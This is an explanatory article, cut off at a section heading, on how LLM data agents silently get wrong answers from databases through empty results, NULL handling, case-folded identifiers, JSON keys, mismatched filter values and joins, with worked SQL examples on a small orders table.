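# Silent failures when AI agents query databases: empty results, nulls, wrong column names and unchecked answers

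## How an agent queries a database and what it gets back

A data agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions about stored records. Someone types a question in ordinary English, the model writes a database query, other software runs the query, and the model turns the output into a sentence. People who cannot write queries can then get figures from a sales ledger or a customer list without waiting for an analyst. Mistakes can be hard to notice, because a query can run without any error, return nothing or the wrong data, and still lead to a fluent answer.

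Companies now let such agents work without anyone watching each query. OpenAI launched a Data agent inside its ChatGPT Work product on 10 September 2026, without publishing a benchmark score for it. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, quotes Arpan Shah, a general manager at OpenAI, who recalled that a year earlier very few of the company's own data questions were answered without someone stepping in. OpenAI reports that nearly all of its product team and more than two-thirds of its go-to-market staff now use data agents, but this doesn't show how often the answers are right. The person reading an answer often has trouble judging whether it is right. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, point out that the reader may be a compliance reviewer or a business user who cannot reconstruct the query. An analyst who wrote the query herself and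 got zero for a region that sells every day would check it again, but a manager who sees only a one-sentence answer in a chat window has no query to check.

### A table and a question

A relational database keeps its records in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and every column holds one type of data, such as text or whole numbers. In the table below, named `orders`, each row is one order.

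| id | region | status | amount | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOUTHWEST | COMPLETED | 120 | NULL |
| 2 | SOUTHWEST | COMPLETED | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | SOUTHWEST | CANCELLED | 200 | NULL |
| 4 | NORTHEAST | COMPLETED | 50 | NULL |
| 5 | NORTHEAST | COMPLETED | 150 | 30 |
| 6 | NORTHEAST | NULL | 90 | NULL |

NULL marks a missing or unknown value. It is different from zero and from empty text. Order 6 has a NULL status, so the table doesn't show whether the order went through.

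Suppose a user asks: "What were completed sales in the Southwest?" Orders 1 and 2 qualify, for 120 and 80, and the right answer is 200. (Sales here means the amount before refunds, so the 20 refunded on order 2 makes no difference.)

SQL is the standard language for putting such a request to a relational database. A query in SQL names the table, the columns or totals wanted, and the conditions that a row must meet:

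`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'SOUTHWEST' AND status = 'COMPLETED';`

The part after `WHERE` is the filter. The database keeps the rows that meet both conditions and adds up their amounts. Writing this line requires knowing the table's name, its column names, and that this company writes the region as SOUTHWEST. The schema, which describes a database's tables, columns and types, gives the names but usually not the spelling of the region. A typical schema lists `region` only as a text column. The filter compares stored characters, so an abbreviation matches only rows where the region is stored as that abbreviation.

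### From the question to the answer

An agent, in the sense used here, is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their output before it answers. The model cannot open a database by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the division of labour. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a schema of its own that sets out what the tool accepts. The model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, and outside software carries it out. For the Southwest question the loop runs like this:

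1. The application sends the model the user's question and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call. It consists of the name of the query tool and, as an argument, the text of an SQL query.
3. The application takes out the query, runs it on the database and puts the output into a result message.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with this result added.
5. The model either makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle from step 3, or writes the answer for the user.

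The model receives only the schema that the developer wrote and the text that the tool returns, not the code behind the tool. If the text after step 3 is ambiguous, the model can resolve the ambiguity only by making another tool call.

Very little at step 2 stops a bad query. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of a standard for connecting models to outside software, includes an example tool named `execute_sql`. Its schema requires the query to be a string of text, so a query with a wrong region code still passes.

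Agents often have more than one database tool. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) studied models that had five tools for SQLite, a compact database system. The tools were for connecting to a database file, listing the tables, fetching the schema, running read-only queries and running commands that change data. The read-only tool accepted an optional limit on the number of rows and returned a string containing either the results or an error message. A model with these tools can inspect the schema and look at a few stored region values before filtering on one, but nothing in the set-up required it to.

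### What can come back

If the model writes `FROM sales` instead of `FROM orders` and no `sales` table exists, the database rejects the query and returns an error message. A server that follows the Model Context Protocol can mark the result with `isError: true`. The protocol's *Errors* page for developers describes such a result as one the model reads and recovers from.

Everything else comes back as a success. The result may be a set of rows, which may be right or wrong. It may also be an empty result, meaning that the query ran without error and returned zero rows, or a single NULL.

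The tool may also return only some of the rows. Suppose the model requests the whole `orders` table so it can add up the sales itself, but the tool returns at most four rows. If it returns orders 1 to 4, the sum for the Southwest would happen to be correct, but completed sales in the Northeast would come out as 50 instead of 200. SQL does not guarantee the order of rows unless the query specifies one, so another run could leave out order 1 or order 2. Unless the tool adds a note that rows were cut, the result looks like a complete table.

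Now let the model make a more natural slip and filter on `region = 'SW'`. No row in `orders` has that value. What comes back depends on how the model happened to phrase the rest of the query:

| The query asks for, where `region = 'SW' AND status = 'COMPLETED'` | What comes back |
|---|---|
| `id, amount` | zero rows |
| `COUNT(*)` | one row containing 0 |
| `SUM(amount)` | one row containing NULL |
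| `COALESCE(SUM(amount), 0)` | one row containing 0 |

When no rows pass a query's filter, `COUNT(*)` returns 0, but `SUM` returns null, "not zero as one might expect", according to PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions*. In *Re: Should Aggregate Functions always return one row?*, a message to PostgreSQL's bug mailing list, the developer Tom Lane recalled that the SQL standard requires the null and said he would have chosen zero himself.

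`COALESCE` in the last line replaces a NULL with another value, here 0. The PostgreSQL manual mentions it for this purpose, and it makes reports tidier, but in this query it also removes the only sign that no orders matched. A region whose matching orders totaled zero would also return 0.

Only the first query in the table returns an empty result in the strict sense. The other three each return a row, so a program that tests whether any rows came back will catch only the first.

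### Signalled and silent failures

The missing table caused a signalled failure, which is a call whose response shows that it failed, for example with an error message or a timeout. The four `'SW'` queries are silent failures, which are calls that report success although their results do not answer the question asked.

In Roig's study, one model corrected a wrong guess about how the database spelled something when the query produced an error, but not when it returned 0. The model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, tended to guess names before looking at the schema. In one task it queried a table called `orders` when the real name was `enterprise_orders`. After an error message, it listed the tables, hit a second error over a column name, fetched the schema and got the query right. On a harder task with the same tables, it sometimes guessed "SW" as the region without sampling the column to see which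 values were in use. Those queries returned 0 with no error message to prompt a correction, and the model never checked the zeros. One researcher made these observations by reading a sample of runs from a small 2025 model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often newer models make the same mistake.

The same thing happens outside SQL when an agent filters records through a web service. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial people-search service. The service returned 28,417 results when the seniority filter was `vp` and the company size was "51,200" (the vendor's notation for 51 to 200 employees), but none when `vice_president` replaced `vp`. Both responses carried HTTP status 200, which indicates success.

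The other two requests failed in the opposite way, by returning more than the caller asked for. When the researchers wrote the size as "51-200", the service returned 160,884 results, the same number as when they left the size out. It had accepted the filter but ignored it, which is called a silent drop. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than an empty result, because a large, well-formed result doesn't look suspicious to a careful reader the way an empty one does.

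Both problems have occurred in test environments that researchers built for agents. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an audit of its own test set-up, a simulated firm with 415 people in its records. The system returned an empty result for query syntax it did not recognise, and the agent concluded that there was nothing to do. It ignored unrecognised field names, so a query meant to filter returned all 415 records, and the agent proceeded as if the filter had worked. The audit also found a third fault, and the study lost six pilot runs to the three combined.

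An agent might read the empty result for `'SW'` and report that the company had no completed sales in the Southwest, when the correct figure is 200. This error is called a false absence, which means telling the user that something does not exist when the query merely failed to find it.

### Why an empty result looks like a "no"

It is reasonable to read "nothing found" as "nothing there", and most everyday use of databases depends on it. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1977) worked out the logic, using the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities each one connects. If the database has no entry in which Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not connect them. This is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database does not record as false.

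Reiter's formal version of the closed-world assumption applies to elementary statements about named things, such as "flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse". If such a statement does not follow from the database, the system adds its negation to the facts and answers queries from the enlarged set. Under the open-world assumption, the system adds nothing, and the statement stays unknown.

In an example from Reiter, there are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and the database records that a and b teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, the answer under the open-world assumption is an empty set, because the database contains no negative facts to prove that any teacher does not teach B. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d, which is surely what the person wanted. Recording all the negative facts would also solve the problem, but they usually outnumber the positive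 ones by too much for this to be practical.

Leaving negative facts implicit is convenient, but Reiter writes that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". The database doesn't meet that condition for order 6, whose status is unknown, so the missing COMPLETED doesn't show that the customer never got the goods.

But the `'SW'` query goes wrong for a different reason, and would do so even on a table with no gaps. It finds no row whose region is SW, so the closed-world assumption leads to the true conclusion that no order has the region code SW. The user, however, is told that there were no completed sales in the Southwest, which is false. That would follow only if this table wrote "Southwest" as SW, which complete records don't guarantee. Reiter's formal language makes this mistake less likely because it gives each type of thing a fixed set of names. The type City,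 for example, might have Toronto, Boston, Paris and so on. An ordinary text column in SQL has no such list, so a query can legally compare it with a string that nobody has ever stored in it.

Queries can also miss records that exist and are spelled as expected. *No Results Is Not Absence*, a practitioner essay on tianpan.co, gives several examples. A support agent searches current tickets when the customer's ticket is in the archive. An order placed a minute ago has not yet reached the copy of the database that the agent reads. Or the query runs under an account without permission to see the row, and the access rules correctly hide it. The essay doesn't measure how often these cases occur, but they all involve ordinary features of company systems. Each can produce the same empty list as a misspelt region or a region with no sales, and the model cannot tell the cause from the list alone.

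## Wrong column names and wrong casing

A wrong name usually produces an error, because the database checks each name in the query against its catalogue of tables and columns before it reads any rows, and rejects the query if one is missing. The mistake can be silent when the database interprets the wrong name as something else, such as a piece of text, a key inside a JSON document or a column of another table. It can also be silent when the query is correct but the program that receives the result looks for a field under the wrong name.

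### When the database rejects the name

In PostgreSQL, the unquoted names `Region`, `REGION` and `region` all refer to the same column. According to PostgreSQL's *Lexical Structure*, the database converts unquoted names to lower case before looking them up and takes double-quoted names exactly as written. Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse, instead stores and looks up unquoted names in upper case, as the SQL standard prescribes, according to Snowflake's *Identifier requirements*.

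Folding does no harm until someone creates a column with a quoted, mixed-case name, as import tools often do when they copy headings from a spreadsheet. After that, queries can refer to the column only by quoting its name exactly.

| Name when the column was created | Name in the query | PostgreSQL | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| `region` | `Region` | found | found |
| `region` | `"region"` | found | error |
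| `region` | `"REGION"` | error | found |
| `"Region"` | `Region` | error | error |
| `"Region"` | `"Region"` | found | found |

The second row shows the problem for a model that habitually quotes every name in lower case. Its queries work on PostgreSQL but fail on Snowflake, even though identical commands created both columns. Amazon's Redshift folds even quoted names to lower case unless someone changes a setting, as AWS's *Names and identifiers* explains. Google's BigQuery uses backticks instead of double quotes and ignores case in column names whether or not they are quoted, according to a migration guide from Snowflake.

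All the errors in the table are signalled failures, so the agent at least has a message to work from. A Snowflake setting, `QUOTED_IDENTIFIERS_IGNORE_CASE`, can make the same kind of mistake silent. It makes Snowflake treat quoted names as upper case, which helps with applications that quote everything. In an example from Snowflake, a database holds two tables, one created as `"Tab"` and the other as `TAB`. The query `SELECT * FROM "Tab"` reads the first table with the setting off and the second with it on, with no error in either case.

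A model can also respond badly to a clear error. In some of the failed runs that Roig read, Granite 4 Small responded to a wrong table name by dropping the region condition instead of fetching the schema, so it answered for all regions. On the `orders` table, that change would give 400 for completed sales in the Southwest instead of 200.

### When the query runs anyway

Standard SQL puts double quotes around names and single quotes around text. If a model writes `WHERE 'region' = 'SOUTHWEST'`, the database compares two pieces of text. They differ, so no row matches, and any database will run the query without an error.

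SQLite has a further problem with double quotes. If a double-quoted name matches no column, SQLite reads it as text instead of raising an error. SQLite lists this among its own quirks and calls it a "misfeature", kept because countless applications depend on it. It dates from an effort to be compatible with an early version of MySQL. Wrong casing does no damage here, since SQLite ignores case in column names, but a guessed name does:

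| Query on SQLite | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE "sales_region" = 'SOUTHWEST' AND status = 'COMPLETED'` | NULL | 200 |
| `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'SOUTHWEST' AND "order_status" <> 'CANCELLED'` | 400 | 200 |
| `SELECT COUNT("refund_amount") FROM orders` | 6 | 2 |

In the first query, the text "sales_region" never equals "SOUTHWEST", so the filter removes every row. In the second, `<>` means "is not equal to", and the text "order_status" never equals "CANCELLED", so the filter silently keeps every row, including the cancelled order for 200. The third query should count the orders that have a refund, but it counts a piece of text once for each row.

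Developers can switch the behaviour off when they compile SQLite (with `-DSQLITE_DQS=0`) or for a single connection. Some drivers, the libraries that connect a program to a database, also have a setting for it, such as Bun's *sqlite.DatabaseSyncOptions.enableDoubleQuotedStringLiterals*. SQLite's command-line program has had it off by default since version 3.41.0 (February 2023), so a developer who pastes the agent's query there may see an error that the agent never got.

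A second silent case needs two tables. Suppose a table `priority_regions` has a single column, `code`, and one row, SOUTHWEST. The model wants completed sales in priority regions and assumes that the column has the same name as in `orders`:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status = 'COMPLETED' AND region IN (SELECT region FROM priority_regions);`

The part in brackets is a subquery, a query inside another query. `priority_regions` has no column named `region`, so the database looks for the name in the outer query's table and uses `orders.region` instead of returning an error. The query then compares each order's region with itself, so every order passes and the result is 400 instead of 200. Microsoft's *Subqueries (SQL Server)* notes that such a query executes without error. The behaviour isn't specific to SQL Server, since an older support note, Microsoft's *PRB*, describes it as consistent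 with the ANSI specification for SQL.

Itzik Ben-Gan, who writes about SQL Server, recommends putting the table's name or a short alias before every column in a subquery. With `SELECT p.region FROM priority_regions AS p`, the database looks for `region` only in `priority_regions` and reports an invalid column name if that table has no `region` column. The prefix also helps in SQLite, which never treats `orders."sales_region"` as text.

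### Keys inside JSON

JSON is a text format that stores data as pairs of keys and values, and many databases let a column hold whole JSON documents. Suppose the company keeps its orders this way, in a PostgreSQL table `order_docs` with one column, `doc`. The document for order 1 is:

`{"id": 1, "region": "SOUTHWEST", "status": "COMPLETED", "amount": 120, "refund": null}`

The operator `->>` takes out the value stored under a key. Here the model has written "Region" with a capital letter:

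`SELECT SUM((doc->>'amount')::int) FROM order_docs WHERE doc->>'Region' = 'SOUTHWEST' AND doc->>'status' = 'COMPLETED';`

The result is NULL, but with `'region'` it would be 200. PostgreSQL doesn't fold the key to lower case, because the single quotes make it a string. The catalogue can't be used to check the key either, because it records only that `doc` holds JSON, and every document may have different keys. When a document lacks the requested key, the extraction operators return NULL "rather than failing", according to PostgreSQL's *JSON Functions and Operators*.

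A NULL from a wrong key looks the same as a NULL from missing data. `doc->>'refund'` gives NULL for four of the six orders because they had no refund, and `doc->>'Refund'` gives NULL for all six. Someone looking only at order 1 couldn't tell the two apart. For `jsonb` columns, PostgreSQL's `?` operator checks whether a key exists, so `doc ? 'Refund'` returns false and `doc ? 'refund'` returns true. The function `jsonb_object_keys(doc)` lists the keys in a document.

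Folding also causes trouble when a query turns JSON into columns. The function `json_to_record` fills an output column with nulls if no key matches the column's name. If the documents had used the key "Region", a query that declared the column as `Region` without quotes would look for `region` and return nulls in that column.

In a Snowflake path such as `src:salesperson.name`, casing matters for the JSON keys but not for the column name. Snowflake's *Querying Semi-structured Data* lists `SRC:salesperson.name` as equivalent to that path, because `src` is a column, but `SRC:Salesperson.Name` as different, because the rest consists of JSON keys. Snowflake's *GET_IGNORE_CASE* describes a function that matches keys regardless of casing. In Databricks, another data platform, whether casing matters for a key depends on whether the query puts it in brackets. In an example from Databricks' *Query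 JSON strings*, the stored key is "owner" and its value is "amy". The query `raw:OWNER` returns amy, and `raw:['OWNER']` returns null.

### Names that change on the way back

Sometimes the database computes the right answer and the program loses it. A query can give its result a heading with the keyword `AS`:

`SELECT SUM(amount) AS TotalSales FROM orders WHERE region = 'SOUTHWEST' AND status = 'COMPLETED';`

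PostgreSQL returns 200, but under the heading `totalsales`, because it converts unquoted names to lowercase. A Python program that reads `row["TotalSales"]` from the result stops with an error. One that reads `row.get("TotalSales", 0)`, which defaults to 0 if the field is missing, passes on a zero. JavaScript gives `undefined` for a missing field, also without an error.

Other layers change names too. In AWS's *Examples of using semi-structured data in Amazon Redshift*, a query for `eventType` finds the value but returns it under the heading `eventtype`. Panther, a security-monitoring service, converts headings to lower case in its JSON output, so `MyFieldName` becomes `myfieldname`. PostgreSQL by default cuts names to 63 bytes, so a model that writes a whole phrase as a heading may get back a shortened one.

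Roig saw this kind of loss in code that a model wrote for itself. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, had to count the customers in a data file and calculate their average age. It often assumed that the `AGE_YRS` column was called `age`. Its code tested whether the column existed, or caught the resulting error, so the wrong name produced an average age of 0.0 or a count of 0 customers. In 21 of 30 runs the model read its output back, recognized that the average couldn't be zero, looked at the file's headings and corrected the code. For most business figures, such as sales in one region, a zero could well be true, so a model wouldn't have that clue.

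### Capital letters in stored values

The rules for names don't carry over to the data. PostgreSQL accepts `REGION` for the column `region`, but it doesn't accept "southwest" for the stored value "SOUTHWEST". What counts as equal depends on the collation, the set of rules by which a database compares and sorts text, and the defaults differ. The query below shows how:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE region = 'southwest';`

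| Database | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 0 |
| SQLite | 0 |
| MySQL | 3 |
| SQL Server | 3 in a standard US English installation |

According to MySQL's *Case Sensitivity in String Searches*, the default collation is `utf8mb4_0900_ai_ci`. It ignores case (`ci`) and accents (`ai`), so "Cordoba" also matches "Córdoba", but MySQL compares binary columns byte by byte. On SQL Server, whoever installs the database chooses the collation, and individual databases and columns can have their own. Running a query like the one above on the actual column is safer than inferring its case sensitivity from the database product.

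Moving an agent from MySQL to PostgreSQL can therefore break filters even when the SQL stays the same. A partial break is harder to notice than a total one. If someone had entered a seventh order as "Southwest", MySQL would include it, but the usual filter on PostgreSQL would leave it out and still return a believable 200.

Writing `LOWER(region) = 'southwest'` makes the comparison ignore case on all four systems, but SQLite's `lower()` normally converts only the letters A to Z. It turns "MÉXICO" into "mÉxico", which doesn't match "méxico". Ignoring case is wrong when "a7" and "A7" are different product codes. MySQL treats them as equal by default, so the query needs a case-sensitive collation such as `utf8mb4_0900_as_cs`.

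### Why models get names wrong

Llama 4 Maverick, like Granite 4 Small, guessed names before looking at the schema. In Roig's SQL tasks, it tended to assume plain lower-case names such as `orders`, `region` and `order_total`, but the database used company abbreviations, such as `LOC_CD` for the region and `ORD_AMT` for the amount. The guesses resemble textbook examples and may come from them.

Telling Granite 4 Small to begin with the schema tool made a large difference. It succeeded in 13 of 30 runs on one of these tasks, and in all 30 on an otherwise similar task that included this instruction. In some of the failed runs, the model had found the right table but kept guessing column names in a loop.

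Granite is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model in the same study behaved differently. DeepSeek V3.1 inspected the schema unprompted and succeeded in all 30 runs of the task where Granite succeeded in 13, so an instruction to inspect the schema could not have raised its success rate. On a harder six-question task, DeepSeek's success rose from 52.9% to 87.5% when it was given a hint, and it stopped guessing the schema. But the hint also covered what to answer when a company was missing from the database, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the schema instruction alone. Since the instruction usually adds one tool call, it seems worth including even for a model that rarely needs it.

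A model that has read the schema can still choose a real column with the wrong meaning. When asked how many orders were "above" a figure such as 24734, Granite and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes compared the figure with the order's ID number, even after seeing the schema. In the `orders` table, three orders have an `amount` above 100 and none has an `id` above 100, so this mistake would return 0, without an error because `id` is a valid column. Roig tentatively suggests that the models make this mistake because training texts rarely use such uneven figures as amounts of money.

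### Getting the names right

Most of these failures yield to a short routine before the first real query:

1. Read the schema, and list all the tables instead of searching for one. A search treats the table's name as a stored value, so folding doesn't apply. On PostgreSQL, a search of the schema for `table_name = 'Orders'` returns zero rows if the stored name is `orders`. On MySQL, the outcome can depend on the server's file system and on a setting, according to MySQL's *Using Collation in INFORMATION_SCHEMA Searches*.
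2. Copy each name letter for letter, and put the table's name or alias in front of every column in a subquery.
3. Quote names where the database needs it. PostgreSQL needs double quotes around a name with capital letters in it, and Snowflake around a name with lower-case letters. On SQLite, leave ordinary names unquoted or write the table's name in front.
4. Fetch a few rows, for example with `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 3`. Use the headings that come back in any code that reads the result. For JSON, list the keys of several documents, since one document may lack a key that others have.
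5. Confirm that the field is filled. `SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(refund) FROM orders` returns 6 and 2, because `COUNT` with a column name skips NULLs. The same test on `doc->>'Region'` returns 6 and 0.

A zero in the last step doesn't prove that the name is wrong, because the column may be empty, but it is a reason to recheck the list of keys. On SQLite, the count can miss a wrong name: `COUNT("refund_amount")` returns 6, as if the column existed. Fetching the values exposes the mistake, because every row contains the text "refund_amount".

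## Why a valid query can return nothing, a null or too few rows

A query can name every table and column correctly and still miss relevant rows. The cause may be a filter value, the handling of NULLs, a join or the permissions of the account that runs the query. All the queries below are legal SQL, so with two exceptions, noted below, the database runs them without an error. Most of these faults can be detected, but often only with a second query.

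### Filter values that the column does not contain

The region code `'SW'` failed because no row contained it. A wrongly cased status has the same effect on PostgreSQL and SQLite, even when the region is right:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE region = 'SOUTHWEST' AND status = 'completed';`

The result is NULL instead of 200. Running the conditions separately shows that `region = 'SOUTHWEST'` matches three rows and `status = 'completed'` matches none, so the status condition is at fault. *SQLens* (2025), a tool that looks for errors in model-written SQL, automates this test by running each comparison between a column and a fixed value by itself and recording the size of the output. The query `SELECT status, COUNT(*) FROM orders GROUP BY status` then lists the spellings that the table uses.

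*Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated query on a trading card database that filtered for the status "legal", when the column held only values such as "Legal", "Banned" and "Restricted". *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a database that stores California as "CA".

Codes are harder because the question contains no clue to them. *Companion Agents* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested on a school database in which the code 52 stands for an elementary school district and 54 for a unified one. The system collects information about stored values before any question arrives, but it still failed to supply these two codes when a question needed them.

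A mismatch in a list of values is less visible, since some rows still come back:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status IN ('COMPLETED', 'CANCELED');`

The American spelling of the second value matches no rows, so the result is 400 instead of 600. Grouping by status would show only one group, although the query named two statuses.

Loosening the filter can return unwanted rows. Sarı (2026), in *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, asked models which state Mercer University is in. Two of the eight models shown searched for any name containing "Mercer" and also got Mercer County Community College, which is in New Jersey.

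A filter with a date in the wrong format can return too few rows or too many. Suppose `orders` had a text column `ordered_on`, with 3 November 2026 written as "2026-11-03". The filter `ordered_on = '03/11/2026'` would match nothing. But `ordered_on >= '01/11/2026'` would match every order since the year 2000, because the database compares text character by character and "2" sorts after "0".

If the column has a date type, PostgreSQL converts the string to a date first. Its usual setting puts the month first, so "03/11/2026" becomes 11 March, and a query meant for 3 November silently fetches the wrong day. "25/11/2026" causes an error because there is no month 25. An agent that writes the day first can therefore query the wrong date without an error during the first 12 days of a month, but gets an error from the 13th onwards.

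When a column stores a time as well as a date, the condition `BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'` misses almost all of 30 November because it stops at midnight at the start of that day. Using `>= '2026-11-01'` and `< '2026-12-01'` avoids this.

### NULL and three-valued logic

A condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown, and an ordinary comparison with NULL is unknown. For order 6, whose status is NULL, both `status = 'CANCELLED'` and `status <> 'CANCELLED'` are unknown. `WHERE` keeps a row only if the whole condition is true, so it discards rows for which the condition is unknown or false.

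| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | false | false | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Swapping A and B doesn't change the result. `NOT` turns true into false and false into true but leaves unknown as it is, so a filter and its opposite can both exclude the same row.

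Suppose a user asks for the value of all orders except cancelled ones:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE status <> 'CANCELLED';`

The result is 400, but the orders not marked as cancelled add up to 490. The filter has dropped order 6, whose status is NULL. The wrong figure looks more convincing because 400 is also the total of completed orders. The gap shows up when the two halves are added together, since cancelled orders come to 200 and "not cancelled" orders to 400, while the whole table comes to 690. In PostgreSQL, `status IS DISTINCT FROM 'CANCELLED'` treats NULL as an ordinary different value and gives 490. Whether order 6 belongs in the total is a business decision, but the first query excludes it without any warning.

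The condition `status = NULL` is never true, even for order 6, whose status is null. A count with this filter returns 0, which an agent could report as "every order has a status". The correct condition, `status IS NULL`, finds order 6.

A query that uses `NOT IN` can return no rows because of a single NULL. Suppose the company records payments in a second table, `payments`, and nobody has yet matched the last payment, a bank transfer, to order 1.

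| id | order_id | method | paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 2 | CARD | 50 |
| 902 | 2 | VOUCHER | 30 |
| 903 | 4 | CARD | 50 |
| 904 | 5 | CARD | 150 |
| 905 | NULL | TRANSFER | 120 |

To find orders without a recorded payment, a model might write:

`SELECT id FROM orders WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT order_id FROM payments);`

The answer should be orders 1, 3 and 6, but the query returns nothing. For order 1, the database has to establish that 1 differs from 2, 4, 5 and NULL. The comparison with NULL is unknown, which makes the whole condition unknown. The same happens to orders 3 and 6, and for orders 2, 4 and 5 the condition is plainly false. The giveaway is that the same query with `IN` finds three orders and the one with `NOT IN` finds none, in a table of six. Stanford CS145's *LLMs and SQL*, a teaching page, recommends excluding NULLs inside the subquery as a precaution. `NOT EXISTS` also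 works:

`SELECT id FROM orders AS o WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p WHERE p.order_id = o.id);`

NULLs also affect sorted queries. `SELECT refund FROM orders ORDER BY refund LIMIT 1` should return the smallest refund, 20, but SQLite returns NULL because it sorts NULLs first. PostgreSQL treats NULLs as larger than any other value, so the query for the largest refund, with `ORDER BY refund DESC LIMIT 1`, returns NULL instead of 30. Adding the condition `refund IS NOT NULL` fixes both queries.

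### Sums, counts and averages

A sum over no rows is NULL and a count is 0, as the `'SW'` queries showed. `AVG`, `MIN` and `MAX` also give NULL. With `GROUP BY`, even the count's zero disappears:

`SELECT region, COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'CANCELLED' GROUP BY region;`

This returns one row, SOUTHWEST with a count of 1. The Northeast has no cancelled orders, so it is missing from the result instead of appearing with a 0. A chart built on this result would leave the region out.

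A sum can be NULL even when rows match. `SELECT SUM(refund) FROM orders WHERE status = 'CANCELLED'` matches only order 3, whose refund is NULL, so there is nothing to add. Adding `COUNT(*)` to the query shows whether any rows matched, since it returns 1 here and would return 0 if none did.

The most damaging mistake with NULLs in arithmetic returns an ordinary number. Suppose the user wants the value of all six orders after refunds:

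`SELECT SUM(amount - refund) FROM orders;`

The orders total 690 and the refunds total 50, so the correct answer is 640, but the query returns 180. Subtracting NULL from a number gives NULL, and `SUM` skips NULLs, so the query leaves out every order without a refund and adds only the 60 from order 2 and the 120 from order 5. `COUNT(amount - refund)` reveals the omission by returning 2 instead of 6.

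`SUM(amount) - SUM(refund)` gives the correct 640 for the whole table, but it gives NULL for cancelled orders alone because their refunds are all NULL. `SUM(amount - COALESCE(refund, 0))` correctly gives 640 for the whole table and 200 for cancelled orders.

`SUM` returns NULL if every value is NULL or if there are no rows to add. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, describe a safeguard that finds sums over columns that may contain NULLs and puts `COALESCE` inside them. If a policy's insurance claims all have a NULL amount, the sum is then 0 instead of NULL. If no rows match, the sum is still NULL, whereas putting `COALESCE` around the whole sum would return 0 in both cases.

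Replacing NULL with zero is only right if NULL means "none". If staff enter refunds a week late, some of the NULLs in `refund` stand for money the company will pay back. Replacing NULL with zero also changes averages. `AVG(refund)` skips NULLs and returns 25, the average over the two orders with a refund, but the average over all six orders, with NULLs counted as zero, is about 8.33.

### Joins that lose or multiply rows

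A join combines two tables. The basic form, `JOIN`, pairs each row of the first table with every row of the second that meets the condition after `ON`. A row without a partner disappears, and a row with two partners appears twice. A query for completed sales in the Southwest goes wrong in both ways if the model brings in `payments`:

`SELECT SUM(o.amount) FROM orders AS o JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.id WHERE o.region = 'SOUTHWEST' AND o.status = 'COMPLETED';`

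The result is 160 instead of 200. Order 1 drops out because its payment has no order number. Order 2 has two payments, so its 80 counts twice. Counting rows doesn't reveal the problem, because the join returns two rows and the region has two completed orders. `COUNT(DISTINCT o.id)` returns 1, which shows that both rows belong to the same order.

`LEFT JOIN` keeps every row of the first table and fills the missing columns with NULL. It brings order 1 back but still counts order 2 twice, so the total becomes 280. Summing `orders` by itself is safer. If the question concerns payments, the query can reduce them to one row per order before the join.

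The join may also use the wrong key. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a query matched `cards.id` with `sets.id`, but the first column identifies cards and the second identifies sets. It should have matched `cards.setCode` with `sets.code`. In the payments example, `ON p.id = o.id` would match no rows because payment IDs start at 901, so the sum would be NULL. If the IDs in both tables started at 1, the join would pair unrelated rows and return a plausible number.

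A schema often uses foreign keys to declare which columns link its tables, but many real schemas leave some of these links out. In Mishra and colleagues' larger test schemas, 23% to 41% of the join paths existed only in application code, so a model had to infer them from column names. Even a join on the correct key can lose rows if the data are inconsistent. Shen and colleagues found a chemistry database in which one table referred to molecules missing from the other. SQLite doesn't check such references by default.

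A filter after a `LEFT JOIN` can undo its effect. Suppose someone wants the orders that nobody paid for with a voucher:

`SELECT DISTINCT o.id FROM orders AS o LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.id WHERE p.method <> 'VOUCHER';`

The query should return every order except 2, but it returns orders 2, 4 and 5. It includes order 2 because of its card payment, and it omits orders 1, 3 and 6 because their `method` is NULL, which makes the comparison unknown. Stanford CS145 compares two similar queries for "users who don't listen to Taylor Swift". The `LEFT JOIN` version returns all four users, including three who have listened to her but have also played another artist. The `NOT IN` version returns only the fourth, who has no recorded listens.

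On SQLite, rows can also go missing when a model writes `=` where it needs `IN`:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders WHERE id = (SELECT order_id FROM payments WHERE method = 'CARD');`

The subquery finds orders 2, 4 and 5, which total 280. SQLite compares `id` only with the first value it gets, normally 2, and returns 80. PostgreSQL rejects the query because the subquery returns more than one row.

### Rows that the account may not see

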